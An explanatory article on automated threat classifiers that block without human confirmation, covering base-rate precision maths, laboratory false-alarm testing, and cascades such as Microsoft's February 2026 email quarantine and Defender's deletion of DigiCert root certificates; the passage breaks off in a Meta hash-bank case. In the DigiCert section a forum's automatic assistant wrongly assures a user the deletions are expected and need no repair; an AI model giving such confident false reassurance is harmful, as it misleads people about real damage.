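# Automated threat classifiers that act without human confirmation: how false positives cascade, and how abstention and escalation limit them

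## What are these systems, and why do they misfire even when they are accurate?

An automated threat classifier scores how likely an item is to be harmful and turns the score into a verdict. The item may be a file, an email, a card payment, a post or a whole user account. Antivirus programs, payment processors and online platforms run such classifiers, and very often the software quarantines the file, declines the payment or takes down the post before any person has looked at it. A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier judges to be a threat. It becomes a wrong block once the system blocks, removes, freezes or deletes the item.

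Classifiers with excellent test scores still wrongly block many harmless items, mainly because threats are rare. Even a small error rate on the harmless majority can produce more false alarms than there are threats. In addition, testers can only measure errors on items already collected and labelled, while a deployed classifier keeps receiving items that did not exist when it was tested.

### From an item to an action

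Software first reduces the item to features, which are measurable properties. For a file, Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) lists the name, the size, the number of sections, partial fingerprints of the content and the entropy. Entropy measures how random the bytes look, and it rises when someone has compressed or encrypted them. A model or a set of rules combines the features into a score. The operator picks a threshold, and any score at or above it produces the verdict "threat". A policy then ties the verdict to an action. The policy is a business decision and can change without any change to the model.

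Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, documents this path for its fraud tool, Radar. In Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, risk scores run from 0 to 99. By default, scores from 65 to 74 mean elevated risk and scores of 75 or more mean high risk. Stripe blocks high-risk payments and lets elevated-risk payments through, although merchants on some plans can queue the latter for review by their own staff. A one-point difference, from 74 to 75, can therefore get a payment blocked. A lower threshold would stop more fraud but also more honest customers, so operators set it by weighing missed fraud against wrongly blocked payments. In Stripe's documented example of a technical fault that prevents scoring, the payment goes through.

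The score can come from a learned model or a hand-written rule. In a learned model, a training procedure adjusts many numerical weights until the outputs fit a collection of labelled examples, and no engineer writes down what makes a file malicious. A hand-written rule is a condition such as "block any message that links to this address". Deployed products combine the two. Microsoft lists more than a dozen engines inside Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. Some are neural networks that examine the full contents of a file. Others include "smart rules" that experts write, heuristic rules that look for a resemblance to known malware, and a monitor that compares the behaviour of running programs with predetermined patterns.

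The difference matters most when something goes wrong. An engineer can read a faulty rule, work out what else it matches and withdraw it. The cause of a model's error is spread across its weights, so engineers can't simply delete it. Their quick fix is usually to add an exception for the items users have complained about, but the model may go on misjudging similar items that nobody has reported.

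### Malware, fraud and content

Antivirus software judges files, scripts, commands and the behaviour of running programs. Microsoft says its Defender software first runs small models and behavioural checks on the device. If they give no clear result, Defender sends a description of the file to Microsoft's cloud service, which often answers within milliseconds. If the description is not enough, the service can request the file itself, scan it and run it in an isolated environment to see what it does. Defender can keep the file closed until the service decides whether to release or block it. A malicious program can do its damage within seconds of opening, so an analyst has no time to review it first, and there are too many threats for any staff to review. Microsoft says Defender blocks five billion threats a month, or roughly 1,900 every second.

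Fraud systems judge payments, orders and accounts. Stripe's *How we built it* (2023), by an engineer on the Radar team, says the fraud tool assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, between the customer's click on "purchase" and the confirmation. It then lets the payment through, blocks it or diverts it to further security checks. No person could confirm a decision that quickly, and customers will not wait at checkout for someone to do so. Retailers who ship goods have more time. *Detecting organized eCommerce fraud using scalable categorical clustering* (Marchal and Szyller, 2019) describes a typical arrangement in which models and rules score each order, and human analysts make the final decision to cancel. But the analysts have only a few hours before shipping and can inspect only a small fraction of the orders.

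Content moderation covers posts, images, videos, comments and the accounts behind them. A platform can compare an upload's digital fingerprint with a hash bank, a stored list of fingerprints of items already judged harmful, and run learned models on material that matches nothing on the list. Both checks can finish before the post goes live, so platforms remove some material before anyone sees it. Other checks run later, after users report a post or when it begins to spread. The platform may delete the item, hide it, limit its reach or suspend the account. The largest platforms receive far more uploads than any workforce could view, and delay gives people time to copy harmful material and post it again. Reviewers therefore tend to see a case after the machine has acted, or not at all.

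### New kinds of item, and errors that spread

A novel category is a kind of item, harmful or harmless, that was absent from the data engineers used to build and test the classifier. Examples include a new family of ransomware, the first release of a small company's accounting program, and a slang word that became popular last week. Operators want their classifiers to stop new ransomware the first time it appears, but a classifier that does this can also block the accounting program.

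*Spotlight on security*, from the antivirus testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, describes how false positives became more common as detection methods broadened. Early antivirus programs matched files against definitions of specific malicious programs and produced few false positives. When malware authors began to vary their code, vendors introduced generic definitions that cover many variants at once, then heuristics that flag similarities to known malware, and later behavioural detection and reputation systems. Each of these methods can also flag harmless software that resembles malware. Encryption tools and system-restore functions are typical examples, because they embed themselves in the operating system much as malware does. Some reputation systems block or warn about any file that the vendor has not yet investigated and added to its whitelist, the list of approved software, so a file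 can be flagged simply because it is new. AV-Comparatives calls false positives inevitable in such systems. Developers and people who use newly released software encounter them often.

An isolated false positive harms one item, such as a program that fails to start or a customer's payment that does not go through. In a false-positive cascade, one mistaken verdict or rule causes further wrong actions beyond the item first misjudged. A vendor might distribute a faulty rule that deletes the same harmless file from every machine that installs the update. Or a platform might store the fingerprint of a misjudged photograph in its hash bank, then remove every copy that anyone posts. Microsoft's email service had a large incident of this general kind in February 2026. A thousand unrelated mistakes and one mistake repeated a thousand times need different remedies, but they can produce the same error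 rate over a year, so the rate alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Abstention and escalation are two measures against wrong blocks. A classifier abstains when it gives no verdict on an item. It escalates when it passes the item to a slower and more thorough reviewer. That reviewer may be a person, as in Stripe's review queue, or another machine, as when Defender's cloud service requests the whole file because the description was inconclusive.

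### Why rare threats make accurate classifiers unreliable

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a classifier judges to be threats, and recall is the share of real threats that it catches. Laboratories can measure both by running a pile of clean items and a pile of malicious ones through the system. Somebody whose file has just disappeared would care more about precision, the share of items judged to be threats that really are threats. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are really threats before any classifier has looked. Bayes' rule connects the four. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

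$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

The numerator is the share of all items that are threats and trigger an alarm. The denominator is the share of all items that trigger an alarm, whether they are threats or harmless.

Many people would call a classifier 99% accurate if it catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. Among 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, it would raise 990 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. Its precision would be about 9%, meaning that only about one in eleven files it blocks is malicious. Catching all 1,000 malicious files would still leave precision at about 9%, so a substantial improvement requires a lower false-positive rate.

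| False-positive rate | False alarms among 999,000 harmless files | Precision at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 99% |

For 99 of every 100 blocks to be correct, this classifier can misjudge only about one harmless file in 100,000. Precision also changes with the share of files that are malicious, even if the classifier stays the same. If an outbreak raised the number of malicious files per million from 1,000 to 10,000, precision at the 1% false-positive rate would rise from 9% to 50%, then fall back to 9% when the outbreak ended. For this reason, precision figures such as those Meta has published for its content enforcement do not transfer to a different stream of items.

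Stefan Axelsson, a Swedish computer scientist, made this argument for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). Contrary to the view then held in the field, Axelsson argued that false alarms are what limits the performance of an intrusion detection system, which is software that searches activity logs for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the full calculation. It assumes a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. A detector that misses nothing and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision is 58%. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, precision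 drops to about 2%, and Axelsson wrote that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

Axelsson assumed that a person would read the alarms, and worried that a security officer would learn to ignore the system. Research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Automatic blocking removes the officer, so the false alarms that a person would have dismissed all become wrong blocks. In that respect, the same proportion of false alarms does more harm in today's systems than in those Axelsson was writing about.

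Marchal and Szyller found the same problem in retail in 2019, when they studied orders placed at Zalando, a large European online clothing shop. They grouped orders that shared details such as delivery address, customer name or payment method, hoping that each group would correspond to one criminal gang's campaign. To test automatic cancellation, they counted every new order in a group as fraud if the group contained at least one order already known to be fraudulent. On more than six million orders from five countries, placed over 35 days in 2018, this rule caught 26.4% of all fraud and wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate orders. Its precision was 35%, so about two of every three orders it would have cancelled were legitimate. Marchal and Szyller judged this too many for automatic cancellation and recommended using the method to decide which orders analysts should look at first.

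The method's precision ranged from 17% in Switzerland to 71% in France, with false-positive rates of 0.3% and 0.1% respectively, so a retailer who had tested it only on French orders would have greatly overestimated it. In nearly 95% of the wrongly flagged orders, the customer had returned some or all of the goods, left part of the bill unpaid or cancelled. A shop that regards such customers as a loss might not mind turning some of them away. Whether a flag counts as a false positive here depends on how the shop defines fraud, which no improvement to the classifier can settle.

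Stripe reports the same false-positive rate for Radar, which does block automatically: it wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Stripe also says that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If that is the share of fraud among all attempted payments, a million payments contain about 1,000 frauds and produce about 999 wrong blocks. Around half of Radar's blocks would then be wrong even if it caught every fraud, and more if it missed some. Radar can still be a good product, since a declined customer can often pay by other means and a merchant may lose much more from a stolen card. But 0.1% of "billions of legitimate payments" is millions of wrong blocks.

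### Why a tested error rate may not hold

The calculations so far took the false-positive rate as known. In practice somebody has to estimate it, and very low rates are expensive to estimate. Suppose that a tester runs $n$ clean files through a classifier and sees no false alarm at all. The true rate need not be zero. If it is $f$, and the files are independent random draws, the chance of a run without any alarm is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that remains compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

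$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A perfect result on 1,000 clean files shows only that the false positive rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, three of every four blocks in the example above would be wrong. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the tester needs 300,000 clean files with no false alarms. If one false alarm occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by $n$, and the tester needs about 470,000 files.

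The assumption that files are independent is also a strong one. Files from the same program share code, so a classifier that misjudges one will probably misjudge others from that program. A collection of 300,000 files from 3,000 programs therefore holds much less information than 300,000 independent files would.

A larger collection solves neither of the remaining problems, because the bound covers only files like those in the test. A false-positive rate is an average over a particular population of harmless items, and it can change when that population changes. Engineers call such change over time drift, and even a small amount can sharply reduce precision. Suppose the classifier's true rate is one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, and a new type of installer then appears and makes up one harmless file in 1,000. If the classifier misjudges half of these installers, they add about 500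 false alarms per million harmless files to the 10 predicted from the test. Precision falls from 99% to 66%, even though the test was sound and the classifier performs as before on the old files. The additional errors all affect one type of software, perhaps from a single developer, who would see a false-positive rate of 50%.

### How testing laboratories count false alarms

Since nobody has a complete collection of legitimate software, testers assemble their own sample. The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives has measured false alarms in its public tests since 2008. As of 2018, it took its clean files from the computers of ordinary users who had agreed to share their data, from magazine discs and common software distributions, and from download sites. These files tended to be somewhat newer and more widely used than those on a typical computer. The laboratory constantly adds files and removes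 those no longer in use.

In March, AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) exposed 20 consumer products to 10,000 malicious files on Windows 11, and also scanned and ran the clean set. The products stopped 99.79% of the malware on average, and the weakest stopped 99.09%. False alarms varied far more, from 2 to 54 per product, with an average of 14. The table compares some of these results with those of the previous round, reported in AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025).

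| Product | Protection rate, March 2026 | False alarms, March 2026 | False alarms, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 99.97% | 2 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 99.93% | 3 | 27 |
| Bitdefender | 99.94% | 4 | 7 |
| Norton | 99.97% | 9 | 8 |
| McAfee | 99.97% | 14 | 46 |
| F-Secure | 99.98% | 19 | 45 |
| K7 | 99.59% | 24 | 8 |
| Panda | 99.17% | 54 | 85 |

Kaspersky had the fewest false alarms in both rounds and Panda the most, so the counts reflect something lasting about a product. Otherwise they are not very stable. Within six months, Microsoft's count fell to a ninth of its earlier level and K7's tripled. Both the products and the clean files changed between rounds, and it is unclear from the figures which change mattered more.

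AV-Comparatives lowers an antivirus product's award if it raises more than ten false alarms. For a product in the best protection group, 11 to 20 false alarms lower the award by one level, 21 to 40 lower it by two, and more than 40 put the product in the bottom class. F-Secure missed 2 of the 10,000 malicious files and Kaspersky missed 3, but F-Secure received the lower award because it raised 19 false alarms. The penalty is meant to keep products from earning high scores by blocking every program they do not recognise, which could stop nearly all malware.

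AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) counts several false alarms within one application as one and excludes tools for cracking software licences. It also estimates how many people use each affected file, from fewer than a hundred to hundreds of thousands or more. Vendors sometimes object that a program was too new and had not yet been whitelisted. AV-Comparatives rejects this excuse and several others, remarking that if it applied such rules consistently, almost all clean software "would be flagged as malware at some point". The appendix also gives each product's name for its detection, which offers a clue to the component at fault. Of the 23 false alarms by Malwarebytes, six have labels such as "Malware.AI" or "MachineLearning/Anomalous", eight are labelled "Malware.Heuristic", and one came from a blocked web address, so both learned and rule-like components seem to have misfired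 in the same product.

The test report does not give the size of the clean set, so its counts can be used to rank the products but not to calculate a false-positive rate. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) does give a size for the March and April round at AV-TEST, a German laboratory, where testers copied more than 1.5 million harmless applications to each computer. Thirteen of the 14 products raised at most two false alarms. If the files are independent, two errors in 1.5 million would put the rate below about one in 240,000 with 95% confidence, comfortably below the one in 100,000 that the worked example required.

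Malwarebytes Premium 5.5 was among those thirteen, yet the same version had 23 false alarms at AV-Comparatives within weeks of that test. Part of the gap may come from procedure, because AV-Comparatives ran its clean files while AV-TEST mostly scans them, but the choice of files probably explains more. According to AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows*, the clean files come from an archive of known benign software that the laboratory has built up over 15 years, and the testers remove doubtful cases such as remote administration tools and password recovery programs. This sensibly ensures that every alarm is truly false, but it limits the impressive figure to established, unambiguous software that vendors have had years to whitelist. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how classifiers will treat a newly released program.

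Neither laboratory can easily catch the worst errors. AV-Comparatives notes that false alarms on files with hundreds of thousands of users or more seldom appear in a test on a given date, because vendors have usually whitelisted such files or notice and fix the mistake very quickly. *Guidelines to False Positive* (2018), from AMTSO, an association that sets standards for testing security software, criticises the plain count of false alarms as too simple because significant false positives are rare, but one of them can do far more harm than a missed threat. Minor cases still deserve a vendor's attention because, as AV-Comparatives points out, the detection rule that misjudges a rare file today can cause a major incident later if the vendor does not correct it.

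## How does one wrong detection become thousands of wrong actions?

A testing laboratory counts a misjudged file once, but on customers' machines the software repeats the mistake and acts on it everywhere the file appears. Several incidents since 2010 are documented well enough to trace from the original mistake to the repair. The most instructive is a week-long failure of Microsoft's email filtering in February 2026.

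### A week of quarantined email

Exchange Online is Microsoft's email hosting service for companies, schools and public bodies. It checks the links in each message. If it classifies a link as phishing, such as a fake login page that collects passwords, it can quarantine the message so that the recipient does not see it. Microsoft tracked the February failure as EX1227432.

The component at fault was a heuristic rule meant to catch new campaigns of credential phishing, the theft of usernames and passwords. Phishers constantly set up new pages, so a useful rule has to catch pages that aren't yet on a list of known ones. According to *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's preliminary post-incident report, a logic error in the rule caused it to mark thousands of legitimate links as phishing.

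Each of those links could appear in many messages, since every invoice from a supplier may point to the same payment page. Several functions then acted on the verdict. Exchange Online quarantined new mail that contained the links. It also removed delivered email and Teams chat messages, because Microsoft's software rechecks them when it reclassifies a link. People could not open the links in the messages they still had. Administrators received warnings that someone had clicked on a potentially malicious link, which normally means a colleague might have given away a password. Other security tools amplified the effect. Microsoft has not disclosed how many users the incident affected.

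The recovery is easier to trace because IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) preserves Microsoft's timestamped status updates. IsDown, which monitors outages of online services, classed this one as minor. The table combines its record with the official start and end times from Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Hours since the start | What Microsoft reported |
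|---|---|---|
| 5 February, 00:26 | 0 | Start of the incident |
| 5 February, 17:36 | 17 | Engineers have found the misjudged links and put them on an allow list |
| 6 February, 05:04 | 29 | Microsoft expects new mail to arrive normally |
| 7 February, 02:22 | 50 | Some customers report newly quarantined messages |
| 9 February, 23:34 | 119 | A fault in unblocking some links is holding up the release of mail |
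| 12 February, 00:31 | 168 | The incident is no longer putting messages in quarantine |
| 12 February, 14:00 | 182 | Official end |

An allow list overrides the filter's result for particular links but does not correct the rule, so any harmless link that the engineers have not yet found can still trigger it. That would explain why the first repair seemed to work on 6 February and had failed by the next day, although Microsoft did not give a reason for the new reports.

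Microsoft's account of the cause also changed during the week. Early updates blamed "ever-evolving criteria" for recognising suspicious email, which could describe almost any part of the filter. By the evening of 7 February the company was blaming an updated URL rule, and the post-incident report later identified the logic error. A hand-written rule is easy to withdraw in principle, but the rollback was delayed by separate bugs in the systems that handle Microsoft's security signatures, the stored descriptions that software uses to recognise threats.

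The closing notice lists the end of the incident as 14:00 on 12 February, but IsDown recorded an update at 16:46 that day in which Microsoft was still reviewing a small portion of messages in quarantine.

Customers had limited ways to fix the problem themselves. An organisation can normally approve a trusted sender, but by default Exchange Online quarantines mail it classifies as high-confidence phishing, even if the sender is on the organisation's approved list. This default protects users when administrators approve too many senders, but it also means that customers cannot rely on their usual exceptions to correct a high-confidence false positive.

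Exchange Online had failed in a similar way before. Cybersecurity News describes incident MO1148487, in which an anti-spam detection flagged safe web addresses because they were nested inside other addresses. Users could not open links in email or Teams, administrators received the same false warnings about clicks, and some mail went to quarantine. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports a further disruption in June and July 2024, when the phishing filter misread the creation dates of certain domains. Phishers often use freshly registered domains, so mistaking an old domain for a new one makes it look suspicious. In that case, the filter may have applied sound logic to wrong data.

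### The deleted root certificates

In the spring of 2026, an update to Microsoft's Defender antivirus caused fewer matches but more drastic action. Defender classified two root certificates as a trojan and deleted them from some computers.

When a browser opens a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a small signed file that ties its name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, a company that checks who controls the name, signs the file. DigiCert is one of the largest. Another certificate normally signs the authority's own, and the browser follows this chain up to a root certificate. No other certificate signs the root, so the computer trusts it only because it is on a stored list of trusted roots. Windows also uses such a list to check who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since.

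If a root certificate disappears from the list, every certificate that depends on it can fail the check, although nothing is wrong with those certificates. One deletion can affect a great many websites and programs. Windows can often download a missing root again, which limits the damage.

The incident began, SecurityWeek reported, when intruders moved from an infected computer into DigiCert's internal support portal, which let support analysts view customers' accounts. There the intruders obtained initialization codes for code-signing certificates that customers had ordered but not yet collected. A code and an approved order were enough to get the certificate. Software publishers use these certificates to prove their identity, so a criminal who holds one can make malware look like it came from a legitimate company. By 17 April DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates, including 27 it explicitly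 linked to the attackers.

Defender then received a detection called "Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha", which press accounts date to a signature update on 30 April. The detection wrongly matched two root certificates, DigiCert Assured ID Root CA and DigiCert Trusted Root G4, according to *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026), a notice on the website of Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team. The notice warns that removing these certificates could disrupt secure web connections and the checking of signed software.

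Reports on Microsoft's support forum came in a burst on Sunday 3 May. In the thread *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha* (Sandlund, 2026), a user asked at 11:33 UTC whether the warning was a false positive and said that many people seemed to be getting it. Another user noticed that two other security products, which would normally have raised an alarm too, had not done so. A third thought that Microsoft was deliberately removing roots that criminals had exploited. At 15:14 a volunteer moderator announced that newer definitions resolved the problem. The correction came within four hours of the first question in that thread but about three days after the reported date of the faulty update. It is unclear why there were so few public complaints in between.

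In *'Cerdigent' high-severity malware was detected*, Hussain (2026) posted a log from an affected system. Defender's main process, running with full system privileges, had deleted both certificates' entries from the Windows registry and recorded a successful quarantine. The forum's automatic assistant replied within 20 seconds that the deletions were expected behaviour and no further repair was needed. That answer stood uncorrected for about 44 minutes, until another user compared the certificate's fingerprint with DigiCert's published list and concluded that the alert was false. A Microsoft moderator agreed the next day.

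Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that some organisations treated the alerts as active infections and went as far as rebuilding entire systems. Administrators made this decision themselves, and it was reasonable because a malicious root certificate would let an attacker impersonate almost any website.

Microsoft acknowledged that the alerts were false and that it had corrected the alert logic. DigiCert's own statement, *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (Hanspal, 2026), also attributes the incident to an error in Microsoft's detection logic and rules out a compromise of DigiCert's certificates. DigiCert calls the misissued certificates of April "a separate event", but Underhill reports that Microsoft later clarified that it had introduced the detections in response to that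 event. The two statements are compatible, since the April event could have prompted Microsoft to write the detections without compromising any root certificate.

The exact mistake is less certain. Underhill, a journalist, calls the detection "overly broad", judging from the outcome. Notebookcheck reports that it matched the cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of the two roots, but doesn't quote Microsoft saying so. If so, a person or an automatic process put the wrong hashes on a list, which is a different error from using a vague pattern. DigiCert's code-signing certificates lead up to Trusted Root G4, so a detection assembled from the stolen certificates could have picked up the root too, though this is a guess. A hand-written or at least hand-named rule seems more likely than a learned model, because "Cerdigent" looks like a scrambled "DigiCert" and Microsoft usually ends the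 names of its learned models' detections in "ml".

### Two older failures

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee distributed a definition file that wrongly identified a Windows component, svchost.exe, as a virus. Windows XP used this program to run many of its background services, including networking. Computers with the then-current Service Pack 3 lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. McAfee withdrew the file within hours, but computers that had lost their connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to visit them one by one. McAfee later said that a change to its testing environment had let the faulty file through.

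On 24 April 2017, a faulty rule at Webroot, another antivirus vendor, classified legitimate Windows files as malware for about 13 minutes, and Webroot's software quarantined them. Webroot also misclassified Facebook as a phishing site. Its software relies on verdicts from a central service, so an error there affects customers' computers as soon as they query the service, without an update file. Firms that manage computers for many small businesses complained that they could not repair thousands of machines by hand, and Webroot released a repair tool about two days later.

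### Adobe documents and Gmail messages

Machine-learning models have also caused such incidents. In April 2025, Exchange Online began marking genuine emails from the software company Adobe as spam. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* quotes Microsoft's explanation that a machine-learning model had misclassified the messages "due to their similarity to email messages used in spam attacks". Spammers copy the notices of well-known companies, so a model trained on those copies may also flag the genuine notices.

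Defender XDR, which combines Microsoft's security alerts from devices, email and user accounts, flagged links to documents stored in Adobe's cloud. Some people who saw the warning checked the links with ANY.RUN, a service that opens suspicious files and links in an isolated environment and shows what they do. Pandagle (2025) reported that free-plan users, whose analyses were public, submitted links that exposed more than 1,700 documents from over a hundred companies. Borncity, a technology blog, also traces the exposure to free-plan users. TechRadar instead says Defender itself submitted the links, but ANY.RUN's public statement, as Pandagle relays it, fits better with users seeking a check.

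None of these documents was malicious. They leaked because people took the warning seriously and followed their security training on doubtful links, except that they used a public tool. ANY.RUN made the analyses private when it noticed the pattern, but it could not retrieve any copies that strangers might already have made. In this respect the incident did more damage than a quarantine, from which a file can be restored intact.

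It is not established whether the model that misclassified Adobe's emails also flagged the links. A common cause is plausible because the two errors happened at the same time and involved the same company, but Microsoft's explanation covers only the emails.

In May 2025, a machine learning model in Exchange Online marked messages from Gmail as spam (incident EX1064599). IBTimes UK lists the incident among the precedents for the February 2026 failure. Gmail carries both ordinary correspondence and a lot of spam, so a filter cannot simply accept or reject everything from it.

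### The stages of a cascade

The incidents differ in scale and in the technology at fault, but most of them pass through the same stages inside the company that made the mistake:

1. The vendor adds or changes a detection, often in response to a current attack. The new rule in Exchange Online was a reaction to new phishing campaigns, and the DigiCert detection followed a theft of certificates by two weeks.
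2. The detection also matches something harmless and widespread. Root certificates and Windows system files are on nearly every computer, and a link can be in any number of messages.
3. A central service or an automatic update carries the verdict to all customers within a short time.
4. The software acts on every match, sometimes in several ways, without asking anyone.
5. People and other programs treat the verdict as true and add actions of their own, such as rebuilding a computer or uploading a document.
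6. Customers complain, and the vendor works out that their separate complaints have one cause.
7. Engineers stop the detection and then begin to undo its effects, which usually takes longer.

Not every incident shows every stage. The public record of the Gmail case contains no sign of outsiders making things worse. The final stages can also overlap, as when Microsoft began releasing mail in February 2026 while the rule was still catching more.

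The errors grew large when vendors distributed the detections and customers' systems acted on them. A logic error on one engineer's computer harms nobody, and in a system that only advised an analyst, the same error would probably produce a few puzzling alerts before somebody asked about them. Vendors have good reason to distribute detections quickly, since a new attack can spread within hours. But unless they release each change in stages, a mistake reaches every customer as quickly as protection does.

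Discovery of a false positive depends heavily on what customers can see. A missing email is much easier to overlook than a computer that will not start, because the recipient may not have been expecting it and the sender may assume it arrived. In the Exchange Online incident, the first status update in IsDown's record came 15 hours after the official start, when Microsoft was still reviewing information from its support staff. The incident began shortly after midnight UTC, which may explain some of the delay.

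### A formula for the size of a cascade

A simple formula separates the quantities that determine how many wrong actions follow from one mistake. Let $m$ be the number of harmless items that the faulty detection matches per hour, $t$ the number of hours until somebody stops it, and $a$ the average number of actions per match. Then the number of wrong actions is

$$W = m \times t \times a$$

Suppose a rule wrongly matches 1,000 messages an hour, and the system quarantines each one and sends an alert about it, so $a = 2$. The rule will cause 34,000 wrong actions if engineers stop it after 17 hours, and 336,000 if they need 168 hours. The two durations come from Microsoft's incident, in which it first reported an allow list after 17 hours and confirmed after 168 hours that no more messages were going into quarantine. The other numbers are invented, because Microsoft has not published how many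 messages its rule matched.

An error that lasts only minutes can do comparable harm if it matches enough items. A classifier that quarantines 100,000 files an hour can quarantine about 21,700 in 13 minutes.

The formula leaves out items that were already there when the verdict changed. Exchange Online searched delivered mail, and an antivirus program may scan an entire disk after an update. With a stock of $B$ existing items that match, the total becomes

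$$W = (B + m \times t) \times a$$

If 50,000 matching messages were already in users' mailboxes, the rule in the example would cause 100,000 further wrong actions. Once the search had finished, stopping the rule quickly would prevent few of these actions. For a root certificate or a system file, nearly all the matches are in $B$, because the item has been on the computer for years.

In practice the quantities are related. If a detection matches a very common file, complaints arrive at once and $t$ is short, which agrees with AV-Comparatives' observation that vendors fix mistakes on popular files very quickly. A detection that catches a few messages a day from small firms might run for months. The total also counts all actions equally. An unnecessary alert takes an administrator a few minutes to handle, whereas McAfee's update disabled computers with perhaps one action on each.

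### Rules, learned models and the way back

The record of large cascades contains more rules than learned models, as the table shows.

| Incident | Component at fault | What it misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee, April 2010 | Malware definition | A Windows system program |
| Webroot, April 2017 | Rule | Windows files |
| Adobe emails, April 2025 | Learned model | Emails that resembled spam |
| Adobe links, April 2025 | Not established | Links to stored documents |
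| Gmail messages, May 2025 | Learned model | Ordinary emails |
| Exchange Online, February 2026 | Heuristic rule | Thousands of web links |
| DigiCert certificates, spring 2026 | Detection logic, probably a rule | Two root certificates |

This does not show that rules are more dangerous. When a rule deletes a system file on a particular day, the error is easy to trace and easy for journalists to explain. A learned model may make just as many errors, but they may be spread over so many kinds of items that customers never recognise them as one incident. The table is also a small selection, and four of its seven rows concern Microsoft's email and link checks, partly because so many organisations use them.

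Much of what happened in the rule-based incidents would also have happened with a learned model, because quarantine software acts on a verdict regardless of how it was produced. A wrong verdict from a neural network reaches as many customers as one from a rule, sets off the same alerts and can remove the same delivered messages, so the same formula applies.

A faulty rule usually comes with a recent change, so engineers who suspect it can compare the time of the change with the time of the first complaints. A learned model can start producing false positives without being modified, because its inputs have changed. If a large company redesigned its invoices and they happened to resemble a current scam, an unchanged filter might start quarantining them that morning, and engineers would have no faulty update to withdraw.

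Models are also harder to repair, because engineers cannot simply remove the faulty part. If a new version caused the problem, operators can return to an earlier one, but they lose what the new version had learned about recent attacks. Adding exceptions is the usual quick fix, but it can be inadequate even when the fault is in a rule. In February 2026, Microsoft received new reports of quarantined mail about 33 hours after it announced its allow list.

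## How does an error pass into other lists, accounts and companies?

In February 2026, a single rule caused all the wrong quarantines at Exchange Online, so Microsoft had only one rule to withdraw. But withdrawing a rule does not correct copies of its verdicts. A platform may store a verdict in a list, count it against the person who posted the item, or share it with other companies, which then act on it as if it were their own finding. Someone has to correct each copy separately, and the people who hold the copies may not know where they came from.

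### How a hash bank repeats one decision

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its hash banks Media Matching Service banks. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American digital-rights organisation, such a bank probably works in the following way. A user report or a reviewer first identifies an image that the platform wants to catch. Software then uses a perceptual hash function to turn that image and others on the site into short strings of characters, and compares the strings. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone adds a watermark or rotates the picture, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Larger edits, such as text laid over the image, usually prevent a match.

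Matching software flags a picture only when it is the same as one already in the bank. Unlike predictive software, it doesn't estimate whether a post breaks the rules, so the quality of the removals depends mostly on the decision to add the picture. The software can remove a million copies of a correctly added picture with hardly a mistake, but every removal is wrong if the picture should not have been added.

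Some hash-list entries flag one post correctly and another wrongly, because an image's hash is the same whoever shares it. A photograph of people killed in an attack may be propaganda when the attackers share it and evidence when a journalist does. The Center for Democracy & Technology considers matching well suited to images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere regardless of context, and wants a person to check matches wherever context matters.

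A software fault can do as much damage as a wrong entry. The organisation's comment cites Meta's enforcement report for the first quarter of 2022, in which the company said it had restored more than 413,000 items wrongly flagged because of a bug in its matching technology.

### The Colombian police cartoon

The best-documented wrong entry is a cartoon that a Facebook user in Colombia posted as a comment in September 2020, during widespread protests over a police killing. The cartoon imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers kicking and beating a person on the ground. The comment had three views and no user reports. Meta's software removed it in January 2022 because it matched an image in a bank for criminal organisations.

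Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation, and the Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. According to the Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta told the Board that a human reviewer had added the image to the bank by mistake. Two reviewers are supposed to agree before an image is added to a bank of this type. The decision does not establish whether two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed.

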